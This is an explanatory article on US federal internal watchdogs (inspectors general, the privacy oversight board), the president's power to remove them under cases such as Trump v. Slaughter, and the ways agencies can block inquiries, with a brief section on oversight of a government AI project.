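# Inspectors general, internal watchdogs and the president's power to remove them

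## What internal watchdogs are and what removal means

Internal watchdogs are officials and bodies inside the executive branch of the United States government whose duty is to find and report that branch's misconduct. The president heads the branch, which includes the departments, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It has four kinds of watchdog: inspectors general, who audit and investigate individual agencies; the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs; the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president about intelligence work that may be illegal; and the lawyers who tell agencies what the law allows. The president appoints the most senior of these people and, with few exceptions, can dismiss them. President Donald Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2020 and again in 2025, which renewed doubts about whether people who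 work under a president can restrain one.

### Four kinds of watchdog

An inspector general heads an office that audits and investigates the agency it belongs to, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), federal law provided for 70 inspectors general in July 2026. The president appoints 35 with the Senate's consent, including those of all the cabinet departments. The heads of smaller agencies appoint another 30, and the heads of legislative offices such as the Library of Congress appoint five.

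Inspectors general can read their agency's records, subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath and hire their own staff. Under the Inspector General Act, neither the agency's head nor the deputy may stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, though the heads of some departments can do so on national security grounds. When inspectors general find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they report it to the agency's head, who must pass the report on to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. But they cannot make the agency fix anything. Their audits end in recommendations, and twice a year they publish a list of those the agency has not carried out. An investigation may lead to criminal charges against an employee or a contractor, but prosecutors, who answer to the attorney general, decide whether to bring them.

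The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a full-time chair and four other members. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board needs a quorum of three members to act. Under its founding statute, which PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reprints in full, the members review the executive branch's actions against terrorism and weigh them against privacy and civil liberties. One of their projects in early 2025 was a report on facial recognition at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They may see agency records, including classified ones, and interview officials, but they have no right to information about covert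 action. To force a private person or company to produce evidence, they must ask the attorney general for a subpoena, and the attorney general may refuse. They report to the president and to Congress at least twice a year, and must list every proposal that the executive branch adopted against their advice.

The Intelligence Oversight Board exists by presidential order, not statute. According to the Ford Library Museum, President Gerald Ford created it in 1976 as a group of private citizens, appointed by the president without a Senate vote, to review intelligence activities of doubtful legality. Its members can warn the president, who then decides what to do.

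Agency counsel, the lawyers who advise an agency, fit the definition of a watchdog least well, because they catch misconduct as a by-product of their ordinary work. They include the general counsel, who is usually a political appointee, the career lawyers under the general counsel, and, in the armed forces, military lawyers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel ranks above them all in one respect, because the executive branch treats its legal opinions as binding. Agency lawyers report to their own superiors, and outsiders rarely see their advice. They have influence because officials tend to consult them before acting. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that before an agency adopts a machine-learning system for national security work, government lawyers should help decide whether to use one at all and what data should go into it.

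These people can establish facts, tell Congress, advise that a plan is illegal, or refuse to take part in it, but none of them can give the president an order. Telling Congress works only if its members respond, for example by holding hearings or cutting a budget. Refusal delays an administration and perhaps embarrasses it, but a determined president can look for a more willing subordinate.

### Where they came from

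The Congressional Research Service traces the Inspector General Act of 1978 to earlier inspectors general and to mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), rather than to Watergate. The State Department had an inspector general by statute from 1959, and the Kennedy administration added one at the Department of Agriculture in 1962. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at HEW, whose own audit and investigative units were weak. A House committee proposed putting those units under a single official who ran no programs and reported directly to the secretary, and Congress created that post in 1976. The 1978 Act extended the model to 12 agencies.

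The Senate committee behind the Act saw an "inherent conflict of interest" when the person running a program also commands its auditors. During the floor debate, Senator Thomas Eagleton called independence the "most important" characteristic of the inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes him but also notes that inspectors general sit inside the agencies they examine. Judging by this history, Congress was thinking of wasteful programs and careless managers. It gave inspectors general independence from the people who run agencies but left the president's power to remove them in place.

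Presidential abuse of power is part of the history of intelligence oversight. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in *The New York Times* that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had run what he called a "massive, illegal domestic intelligence operation" against the antiwar movement under Nixon. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) recounts how the story helped lead to a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee. The committee uncovered abuses at the CIA, the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and the National Security Agency, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. These included two National Security Agency programs previously unknown to the public, SHAMROCK and MINARET, which monitored messages entering and leaving the country.

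Ford answered with an executive order on intelligence. He announced its main points and a new Intelligence Oversight Board, chaired by Robert Murphy, live on television on 17 February 1976, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Intelligence Community*. His package also provided for action against people who disclosed classified intelligence, even though disclosures in the press had helped prompt the reforms. According to the CIA's historical article *Intelligence Reform Mid 1970s*, there "seems little doubt" that neither the Church Committee nor Ford's order would have come about without Hersh's stories, since earlier books by critics of the agency had not moved the White House to act. This can't be proved, but the sequence of events supports it.

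The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board came out of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush set up a civil liberties board in the Justice Department by executive order in August 2004. Congress then followed a recommendation of the commission that had investigated the attacks and created its own board by law, which it made an independent agency in 2007. Congress found that the government might need more power to fight terrorism, and that such a shift called for stronger checks and balances.

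### What it means to remove an official

At-will removal is dismissal that needs no reason. Most private employees in the United States can be dismissed this way, and so can a secretary of state. The president can usually remove presidential appointees at any time unless a law provides otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026).

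For-cause protection is a law that allows an official to be dismissed only for stated faults, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Tenured professors have similar protection. The clearest example among inspectors general is the one at the Postal Service, who can be removed only for cause, and only by a large majority of the service's governors with the agreement of three postal regulators. Federal Trade Commission members had for-cause protection from 1914 until the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

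A fixed term may discourage a president from firing an official early, but it does not forbid it. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for example, have six-year terms but no clause limiting their removal to cause. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit let the dismissal of two members stand while their lawsuit continued, noting that the statute "contains no language restricting the President's removal power."

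Most inspectors general are protected by a notice requirement, which is a weaker safeguard than for-cause protection. The president may remove the inspector general of a cabinet department for any reason, but must send both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). Members of Congress can object during that time, but the rule gives them no vote on the removal.

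Removal law also depends on an officer's rank. A principal officer, such as the secretary of defense, is a senior official whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and who answers only to the president. The D.C. Circuit put the members of the privacy board in the same class because they "report to nobody except the President." An inferior officer has some executive authority but works under a more senior appointee. For example, a United States attorney, the chief federal prosecutor of a district, works under the attorney general. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling left open whether the president can personally dismiss inferior officers whom agency heads appoint. That question matters for the 30 inspectors general at smaller agencies, some of whom work under boards that can remove them only by a two-thirds majority.

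An acting official fills a vacant post temporarily, without Senate confirmation to it. When a department's inspector general leaves, a deputy whom the inspector general has named in advance takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice, and that person must have recent experience in an inspector general's office. Acting officials are no safer from removal than confirmed ones. Two of the four inspectors general whom Trump removed or replaced within two months in 2020 were acting (Todd Garvey, *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, 2021).

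### Why a government AI project raises the question

A government AI project here means an effort to build or operate the most capable AI systems under federal control, whether an agency or a contractor runs it. Officials would probably classify much of the work, so reporters could not lawfully inspect it and few outsiders could learn enough to sue. Deeks argues that judges who did hear a case would largely defer to the executive on national security. She also doubts that Congress could provide the missing oversight, because too few staff, limited expertise and politics already hamper its oversight of secret programs, and only some members see the most sensitive material. Even the notice that the CIA's inspector general is being removed goes only to the intelligence committees.

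AI adds a further difficulty, creating what Deeks calls a "double black box" in which outsiders cannot see the secret decision and the officials who make it may not know why a system recommended what it did. More of the burden of oversight would therefore fall on people inside the government who already have clearances.

It is uncertain how much insiders could do, and Deeks does not claim that they would be enough. She wants them to work alongside Congress, the courts, foreign allies, states and technology companies. She writes mainly about AI tools that military and intelligence agencies are adopting, such as software that searches drone footage for threats, and she does not assume that officials act in bad faith. A president who meant to misuse an AI project would be a harder case, because the president has the final say on what stays secret and could dismiss most of the officials in a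 position to object.

### Four questions to ask of any watchdog

An inspector general's job security depends partly on who can dismiss them. The Postal Service's inspector general and the Pentagon's have the same title but very different protection from removal. Legal protection may also matter less than it appears to. An essay in the legal journal Lawfare (2025), published days after the January 2025 firings, argued that the independence of inspectors general depends less on legal protection than on whether Congress defends them, and considered it unlikely that Congress would.

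A watchdog may keep its staff and budget and still learn nothing useful if it is denied access to information. For example, if a president ran part of an AI project as a covert action, the privacy board would have no right to information about that part, whatever its members suspected.

Congress gives the inspectors general of large departments their own appropriations accounts, which makes it harder for an agency's head to divert the money. At smaller agencies, the inspector general's money is part of the agency's budget. Leaving a watchdog's seats empty can do as much harm as cutting its budget. When dismissals and a planned departure left the privacy board with one member in 2025, the staff could continue approved work but the board could not open or close a project, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet.

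Eight of the 17 inspectors general whom Trump fired in January 2025 sued because he had sent Congress neither the notice nor the reasons that the law requires. Judge Ana Reyes agreed that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. She found that they had not shown irreparable harm and that, even if she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the notice and reasons and remove them again after 30 days.

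## The president's power to fire officials and the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

The fired inspectors general's lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, concerned the notice requirement. The larger dispute is over how far Congress may restrict the president's power to dismiss people in the executive branch. Unitary executive theory, the view most favorable to presidents, holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control or dismiss those who use it. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices adopted much of this theory in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair competition and consumer deception.

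### The argument for presidential control

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, argued roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president and makes the president responsible for the faithful execution of the laws.
2. No one can execute every law alone, so the president needs officers, who use the president's power and not their own.
3. Voters can hold the president responsible for what these officers do only if the president controls them.
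4. A president who can't dismiss an officer doesn't control that officer.
5. Congress therefore can't forbid the president to dismiss one.

The first step relies on the Vesting Clause, the opening words of the Constitution's article on the presidency. Roberts supported the third with the debates at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Most states then had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent, and some delegates objected to putting one person in charge of the national government. Edmund Randolph called a single executive "the foetus of monarchy." James Wilson replied that a group in charge is more likely to cover up wrongdoing than to prevent it. Alexander Hamilton later argued in *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting ratification, that when several people share executive power the public can't tell whom to blame.

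Roberts cited the First Congress to support the claim that control includes dismissal. In 1789, while setting up a department of foreign affairs, members of the House of Representatives disagreed about who could dismiss its secretary. Some thought the Senate had to agree, since it had agreed to the appointment. Others thought Congress could settle the matter as it liked. James Madison argued that the Constitution had already given the power to the president and that Congress had no right to reduce it. His allies persuaded the House to delete a clause making the secretary "removable by the President," because it might imply that Congress was granting the power. They replaced it with a clause about who would keep the department's papers if the president removed the secretary. Lawyers call this episode the Decision of 1789, and Roberts took it as confirmation that removal is part of the executive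 power.

### Agency heads or everyone

The theory has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the president must be able to dismiss the heads of agencies, who then manage their staff under whatever rules Congress sets. In the strong version, no law may protect anyone who uses executive power, down to a career lawyer or an investigator in an inspector general's office. Only the weak version lets Congress protect an inspector general whom an agency's head appoints.

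The five steps don't obviously apply only to agency heads. An employee who decides which company to investigate also uses executive power, and Madison spoke of a "chain of dependence" that ran from the lowest officers up to the president. At oral argument in *Slaughter*, the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic of his position applied to inferior officers and perhaps career civil servants, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent. Accepting only the weak version requires an extra premise, most likely that control over the head of an agency gives a president enough control over everyone below. The Constitution offers some support for this premise because it lets Congress authorize department heads to appoint inferior officers, and courts have long held that the power to appoint includes the power to dismiss, according to the Congressional Research Service.

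### The case against the theory

Sotomayor, joined in dissent by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, began with the Constitution's text. The only removal procedure it contains is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. She argued that the Vesting Clause can't resolve the dispute, because the dispute is about what "the executive Power" included. In England, Parliament often restricted the Crown's ability to dismiss even senior officials, and American states with similar vesting clauses did the same to their governors. She saw no sign that the drafters, who had just fought a king, meant to give a president more power over officials than the king had. She also read the president's responsibility for executing the laws as a duty that limits presidents more than it empowers them.

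The dissenters also argued that Congress creates the offices. There would be no FTC without a statute, and the president can't fill a senior post without the Senate's consent. If the power to dismiss follows the power to appoint, that suggests the president and the Senate share it. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint." Roberts replied that "displace" may have meant "replace," and that by 1793 Hamilton counted removal as part of the executive power.

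The two sides disagreed most sharply about the Decision of 1789. Sotomayor argued that the House debated whether the Senate had a role in dismissals and never voted on whether Congress could limit the grounds for them. She cited the law professor Saikrishna Prakash, whose work the majority also relied on. He concluded in 2006 that the Decision of 1789 did not deny Congress the authority to modify the president's removal power. Roberts called the two questions "one and the same." He argued that if the Constitution itself gives the president the power to remove officials, Congress can no more limit that power than it can limit the power to pardon.

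That is an inference about what the decision implied, and it isn't evidence that members of the House had drawn the same conclusion. Madison's position is unclear. In the same year he suggested that the comptroller of the Treasury, who settled claims, perhaps ought not to serve at the president's pleasure, but Roberts pointed out that Madison actually proposed a fixed term that the president could cut short. The record gives good support for a president's power to dismiss officials without asking the Senate, but much weaker support for a power that Congress can't limit.

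Later practice is also mixed. The Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt from 1790, included the vice president and the chief justice, whom no president could dismiss from their main posts. Roberts answered that the other three members were cabinet secretaries, so the president controlled a majority. Congress set few limits on removal for most of the nineteenth century. In 1887 it gave for-cause protection to the members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Over the next 140 years it copied that model for dozens of agencies, in laws signed by presidents of both parties.

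Critics of the theory also dispute that accountability depends on the power to remove officials. Even under the old law, a president chose the FTC's chair and could influence its budget, and the agency's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. Justice Joseph Story warned in 1833 that an unlimited removal power could turn officials into "the mere tools and creatures of the president."

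The accountability argument is weaker still when the official is a watchdog. Roberts quoted Hamilton's view that a single executive gives the people two safeguards: the pressure of public opinion and the chance to discover misconduct easily. A president who fires the person investigating the administration remains responsible for the administration in theory, but the public loses a means of discovering what went wrong. A defender of the argument can reply that the firing is public and voters can punish it. That reply works better for a consumer agency than for a classified program whose failures voters may never hear about.

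### The cases before 2026

The Supreme Court's first major ruling on the question, *Myers v. United States* (1926), concerned Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed him without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required, and Myers sued for his unpaid salary. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held the statute unconstitutional. He reasoned that presidents can't execute the laws alone, so they must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible. The statute gave the Senate a veto over dismissals but didn't limit the grounds for them, so Taft's broad language went further than the case required.

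Nine years later, a unanimous Court took a different view in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, in a one-line letter that stated no cause. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for back pay and won. The Court called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because the agency reported to Congress, assisted courts and filled in the details of a general standard. It concluded that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. It added that officials who can be fired at will can't be relied on to stay independent of the person who can fire them, a point that also supports protecting watchdogs from removal.

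*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is the closest the Court has come to approving job protection for someone who investigates the executive branch. The case concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated crimes by senior officials and whom the attorney general could dismiss only for cause. Prosecution is plainly an executive function, so the Court stopped sorting officials by category and asked whether the protection interfered with the president's own constitutional duties. It ruled 7 to 1 that the protection did not, with Justice Antonin Scalia dissenting. Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999, but the Court has never overruled the case.

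Starting in 2010, the Court expanded the president's power to remove officials. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned the board that oversees auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the commissioners had the same protection. It held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control, so it struck down the board members' protection and left the board in operation. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) went further and struck down for-cause protection for the director of an agency led by one person. Chief Justice Roberts described two exceptions to the president's removal power, one for expert commissions like the FTC and one for inferior officers with limited duties.

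*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency has less power over the public than the consumer bureau, but the Court held that this made no difference. It also ruled that the shareholders who had sued couldn't undo the agency's actions unless they showed that the director's unlawful protection from removal had harmed them.

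The Court also considered removal in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from Trump's prosecution over his attempts to overturn the 2020 election. The majority held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that belong to the president alone, including the power to remove executive officers he appointed. Prosecutors had alleged that Trump threatened to replace the acting attorney general, who would not support his claims about the results. The Court ruled that they could not charge him over his discussions with Justice Department officials. A president who fired an inspector general to stop an investigation would therefore have a strong claim to immunity from prosecution for the firing itself, although Congress could still impeach him.

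### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025 he fired her and the other remaining Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal in the statute. Both sued, though Bedoya later resigned. A district judge ruled for Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same statutory wording. The Supreme Court put the judge's order on hold and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

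Roberts held that the FTC plainly exercises executive power. It administers some 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. He then argued that the Court's later cases had already left little of *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Morrison* the justices had acknowledged that the FTC's powers were executive even in 1935. In his view, *Humphrey's Executor* still stood only for the point that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the rule, and he overruled the rest.

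Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years, and Roberts answered that this was "precisely the problem." Commissions that don't answer to the president, he wrote, tend to answer to Congress instead, and Congress can't acquire another branch's power by using it for a long time. He also rejected her fallback argument that courts should allow any reasonable limit on removal. Under that test, he wrote, Congress could take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor replied that the precedent had been law for nearly a century without such a takeover, and that courts could still strike down a limit that prevented a president from doing the job.

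Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. He wrote that Congress had given commissions the power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed presidents couldn't control them. Now that presidents can, a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a rule from a second agency and a prosecution by a third. Congress would struggle to take the powers back, because a president would veto the attempt and an override requires a two-thirds majority in both houses. Gorsuch wants the Court to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking and judging any agency can do.

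Sotomayor emphasized in her dissent that other safeguards depend on removal protection. If the president can fire members at will, a cap on members from one party achieves little, because the president can fire everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term can end on any day. When the Court ruled, the five-member FTC had two commissioners. The privacy board, whose dismissed members sued in *LeBlanc*, has the same weakness because its limit on seats per party doesn't stop the president from firing the people who hold them.

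### What the Court left open

Roberts listed some matters that the ruling did not decide. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join that part of the opinion, which leaves it with the support of five justices. One undecided matter is the position of judges on bodies such as the Tax Court, who sit outside the ordinary federal judiciary. Another is where executive power ends. On that question, the Court recalled an earlier distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may simply help Congress legislate.

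That distinction could matter for watchdogs, because a body that only investigated and reported might fall outside the rule. The privacy board comes fairly close to that description, though its members have no for-cause protection. Inspectors general are a harder case, because a court could easily class them as executive officers based on their subpoenas and criminal referrals.

The majority did not discuss inferior officers or civil servants directly. *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which let Congress protect inferior officers appointed by department heads from removal, still stands, as does *Morrison*. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that Roberts's statement that presidents may remove their subordinates at will was "extraordinarily broad," and she noted that the Court cited no exception for the civil service. Gorsuch described the holding more narrowly,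 as covering principal officers who exercise executive power in the president's name. By his description, the Court has accepted the weak version of the theory, though much of Roberts's reasoning would also support the strong one.

A president may be able to gain more control over officials without further court rulings. At a commission where only the members can dismiss the inspector general, the president can now replace the members and let their successors do it. Gorsuch pointed to a 2026 regulation that moved "tens of thousands" of additional career positions into a category without the usual civil service protection.

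It is also unclear whether the notice requirement for inspectors general is constitutional. The requirement only delays a removal, so it intrudes on the president's power far less than the FTC's law did. But Roberts treated removal as no more subject to Congress's control than the pardon, and a court that took this literally might strike down even a waiting period.

### The Federal Reserve exception

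On the same day, the Court decided the case of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Cook for cause, citing allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. Judge Jia Cobb blocked the removal in September. According to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*, Cobb found that Cook had probably been entitled to notice and a hearing, and that conduct from before she took office was probably not a legal ground for removing her.

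The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order while the lawsuit continued, but the Court refused in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts, Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters formed the five-justice majority (Lucas, *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*, 2026). They held that the governors' protection is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a removal takes effect (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Roberts wrote that accepting the government's position would in effect turn for-cause protection "into at-will employment" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office*, 2026).

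The Court justified the exception for the Federal Reserve on historical grounds. In 1791 and 1816 Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy and were largely free of presidential control, and the majority treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. Sotomayor agreed that the founders wanted to keep politics away from the money supply but asked why the principle should stop there. She also doubted that the comparison was exact, since the modern Federal Reserve can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would be hard to make a similar historical argument for the modern inspectors general and the privacy board, which are much more recent.

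Cook's victory is also limited. The majority declined to define "cause," so Trump could try to remove her again with proper notice, as Semafor reported. Whether he can do so will depend partly on the facts of the allegations, according to Ballotpedia. Still, the ruling shows that procedure can protect an official when the statutory limit on removal is valid. The statute would mean very little if a president could declare that cause existed and fire the official immediately.

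### Getting the job back

Myers and Humphrey's executor sued for back pay. Back pay can largely compensate a fired watchdog years later, but the office will have spent those years without its head. Officials fired in 2025 therefore asked judges to reinstate them immediately.

Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board, and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board both won such orders. Harris's board helps protect whistleblowers because it hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. On 22 May 2025 the justices suspended the orders, with Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson dissenting, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Wilcox*. In its unsigned order in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court said the government was likely to show that both boards exercise "considerable executive power." It also said the government risked more harm if a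 removed officer kept using that power than a wrongly removed officer risked by being unable to do her job.

This way of weighing harm disadvantages watchdogs because it compares the government's loss with the officer's and leaves out the people who depend on the office, such as an employee whose complaint goes unheard. Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It added that its temporary orders, though not final rulings on the law, should guide lower courts in similar cases. After that, even a dismissed official supported by a statute and a 90-year-old precedent could expect to remain out of office during the lawsuit. Judge Reyes's refusal to reinstate the inspectors general also depended on the question of harm.

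In *Slaughter* the government argued that courts have no power to reinstate a principal officer. The majority did not need to decide this because it held the dismissal lawful. Sotomayor rejected the argument in a footnote. English and American courts had long settled disputes over public offices through quo warranto, a suit to test who holds an office lawfully, and mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a duty. In 1959 the Court ordered the reinstatement of a dismissed federal employee.

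### The Special Counsel

The 2025 removal case most similar to a watchdog's involved the head of the Office of Special Counsel, and it never reached a final decision on appeal. The office takes reports of wrongdoing from federal employees, protects those employees from retaliation, and enforces limits on federal employees' political activity. It is separate from the special counsels whom the Justice Department appoints to run sensitive criminal investigations. Its head serves a five-year term with protection from removal without cause.

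On 7 February 2025 the White House dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in an email that gave no reason. Judge Amy Berman Jackson returned him to office within days, and later that month the Supreme Court put off a decision on the government's request to intervene. While back in office, Dellinger challenged the mass dismissal of probationary federal workers, and the Merit Systems Protection Board temporarily suspended some of those dismissals at his request. On 1 March Judge Jackson ruled in his favor, reasoning that the office could not do its work without independence and that its head had little executive power. Four days later the D.C. Circuit let the dismissal take effect while the government appealed, and on 6 March Dellinger dropped the case.

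He had a better argument than Slaughter did. In *Seila Law* the Court had distinguished his office from the consumer bureau because the office deals only with federal employers and employees and can't bind private parties. Roberts's clearest definition of executive power in *Slaughter* likewise refers to agencies that carry out a law against private parties. But the special counsel is the sole head of an agency, and *Collins* ruled out even modest protection for sole heads, however limited the agency's powers. A future special counsel would have to persuade the courts that policing the government from within is a different kind of power from governing the public.

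## How an inspector general investigates, and how an agency can block one

An agency can stop an inspector general's inquiry without anyone being fired, by delaying records or withholding security clearances. The heads of defense and intelligence agencies can also forbid an inquiry outright. The Inspector General Act, now chapter 4 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, sets the rules for ordinary inquiries.

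### From a tip to a published report

Inquiries often begin with a complaint from an employee. The inspector general must keep the employee's name secret unless the employee agrees to release it or the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. Managers may not punish the employee for the complaint, even if it turns out to be wrong, unless the employee lied or willfully disregarded the truth. Inspectors general can also open any investigation they judge "necessary or desirable" without a complaint.

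Inspectors general have a right to "timely access" to all of their agency's records. A secrecy law overrides that right only if it names the inspector general and limits access. Congress added this rule in 2016 after a long dispute at the Justice Department, where the FBI had withheld grand jury, wiretap and credit records from the department's inspector general. The department's Office of Legal Counsel had partly sided with the FBI in 2015. Inspectors general outside the Justice Department still need the attorney general's permission to see evidence from grand juries, which hear it in secret before deciding on criminal charges. The attorney general may refuse if disclosure would probably harm a prosecution or seriously threaten national security, among other reasons, but must explain the refusal to Congress within 30 days.

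An inspector general's right to records is easier to enforce against a contractor than against the agency itself. If a contractor ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply, but inspectors general may not subpoena federal agencies. The Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena witnesses other than federal employees, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice.

Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general whose request is unreasonably refused must report the refusal to the agency's head, who may be the person behind it. The inspector general must also describe serious obstruction in the next semiannual report. These reports cover the six months ending in March or September, and the inspector general has a month to finish each one. The agency's head then has 30 days to send it to Congress, so Congress might not learn of a refusal in early April from the report until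 the end of November. An inspector general can tell a committee sooner, because the Act does not authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress, apart from an exception for tax records.

If the evidence suggests a crime, the inspector general must promptly tell the attorney general. Agents in many offices can make arrests and carry out searches, but only under the attorney general's authority. The attorney general can suspend these powers for an office that breaks Justice Department guidelines, and no court can review that decision.

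The inspector general sends the recommendations from an audit or other review to the agency's head and to Congress, and posts them online within three days. The agency has six months to respond to an audit's recommendations and a year to finish whatever it agrees to do. If it misses the second deadline, the matter stays in the semiannual reports until the agency acts. An agency can also close the matter by deciding that no action is necessary. Inspectors general don't have to publish classified material, so the public may never see the results of an audit of a secret program.

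The faster procedure for flagrant problems is called the seven-day letter. Under the U.S. Code, the agency's head may attach comments before sending the report to Congress, and the provision contains no penalty for missing the seven-day deadline.

### The power to forbid an inquiry

Agency heads normally may not stop an inquiry, but Congress made exceptions for agencies that handle national security secrets. The CIA's exception is in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. A separate statute in the Code, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, covers the watchdog under the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies. The Energy Department, which looks after nuclear weapons, has a narrower exception, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*.

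| Official | What the official may block | Required finding | How Congress learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Audits, investigations, subpoenas or access involving operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | "necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States" | The inspector general tells Congress within 30 days, and the secretary gives reasons within 30 days after that |
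| CIA director | Any audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena | "necessary to protect vital national security interests of the United States" | The director gives reasons to the two intelligence committees within seven days |
| Director of national intelligence | Any investigation, inspection, audit or review | The same wording as for the CIA | The same procedure as for the CIA |
| Secretary of Energy | Access to certain nuclear secrets and intelligence | Necessary to protect national security or prevent significant harm to it | The secretary explains the decision to the inspector general within seven days, and the inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress |

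None of these officials needs approval from a judge or Congress. The secretary of defense has the most control. In the listed areas, the Pentagon's inspector general works under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control," so the secretary can steer an inquiry as well as stop it. Congress might wait 60 days for the secretary's reasons, and a short operation could be over by then.

The attorney general and the secretaries of the Treasury and homeland security have similar powers. The homeland security provision, published on govinfo, covers information whose disclosure the secretary thinks would endanger people under Secret Service protection, including the president.

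The intelligence directors must explain a decision to stop an inquiry sooner than the secretary of defense must, but only to the two intelligence committees, and the explanation may be classified. The inspector general can send the committees comments on it. But the director may withhold parts of the explanation from the inspector general to protect intelligence sources and methods, so the inspector general might have to respond to reasons they haven't fully read. Outsiders can't tell how often directors have stopped inquiries. The power may also limit investigations without any formal order, if inspectors general avoid inquiries they expect a director to stop.

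These limits were a compromise. The CIA was the last major agency without a statutory inspector general when Congress created the post in 1989. Kaiser (1989) explained in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* that the new office had more autonomy than the internal one it replaced but less than its counterparts at other agencies.

The intelligence inspectors general have a stronger position in one respect. If they can't obtain important documents after trying every alternative, they must report directly to the intelligence committees instead of complaining to their own director. They must also do this if they can't settle a dispute with the director about their work, or if an investigation focuses on a senior intelligence official. The duty doesn't cover investigations of the president or White House aides, because they aren't intelligence officials.

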